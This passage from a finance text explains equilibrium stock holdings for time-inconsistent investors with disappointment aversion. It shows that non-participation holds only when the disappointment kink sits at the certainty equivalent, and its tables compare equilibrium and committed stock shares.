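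With one trading day left, keeping all her wealth in the stock offers an expected gain of 0.03% and carries a risk penalty of 0.35%, so the 8% drift does not compensate her for the risk over one day. The position becomes worthwhile only if she must hold it for at least 0.48 years, or nearly six months.

With logarithmic utility, the effective tolerance is √A / (√A + c), the same factor as in the rank-dependent log investor's best choice. As in that case, the only solution is A = 0 throughout, so the investor never buys stock.

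Liang, Wang and colleagues prove that holding no stock is the unique equilibrium among bounded, right-continuous strategies that depend only on time. The result holds for every β > 0 and every concave utility function with positive slope at 1. They note that it agrees with what Andrew Ang, Geert Bekaert and Jun Liu observed in 2005 about disappointment-averse investors in a discrete-time model.

Non-participation does not require strong disappointment aversion. The next table compares the equilibrium with the best constant stock share a log investor could commit to for ten years.

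| β | Best constant share | Worth of 100 with that share | Worth of 100 in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200% | 223 | 223 |
| 0.01 | 199% | 221 | 100 |
| 1 | 156% | 163 | 100 |

An investor with β = 0.01 has almost the same preferences as a log investor, yet in equilibrium she loses the whole benefit of the stock market. This results from the game between her selves, as it does for the rank-dependent investor with constant weighting. The outcome again depends on how often she can change her stock share. With β = 1, she would hold 62% in stocks for the last year if she could change her share once a year, but would never hold any if she could change it every month.

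Under generalized disappointment aversion, which Bryan Routledge and Stanley Zin proposed in 2010, an outcome is disappointing only if it falls below δ times the value of the gamble. If δ differs from 1, the kink lies away from the sure outcome, and the outcomes of a small enough risk almost never reach it. The tolerance at the horizon is then the same as without disappointment aversion, and there is a unique equilibrium with stock in the same class of strategies. With power or logarithmic utility, the investor's stock share is always below the Merton share before the horizon and converges to it as the horizon approaches.

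Liang, Wang and colleagues also found an equilibrium for δ ≠ 1 in a market where the drift changes once, at a random time that the investor can observe. The result requires her relative risk aversion to lie between 0 and 1. After the change she follows the solution for known coefficients, and before it she takes that later behaviour into account.

For a log investor with β = 1 in the running market, their formula gives the following stock shares.

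| δ | Ten years left | One year left | At the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 147% | 78% | 200% |
| 0.99 | 136% | 18% | 200% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The prediction that disappointment-averse people avoid stocks therefore holds only if the kink is almost exactly at the certainty equivalent. Moving the kink by 1% restores most of the investment ten years before the end, although the investor still holds little stock in the last year until shortly before the end. Experiments could hardly distinguish δ = 0.99 from δ = 1, so evidence of disappointment aversion does not by itself show that an investor with a long horizon would stay out of the market.
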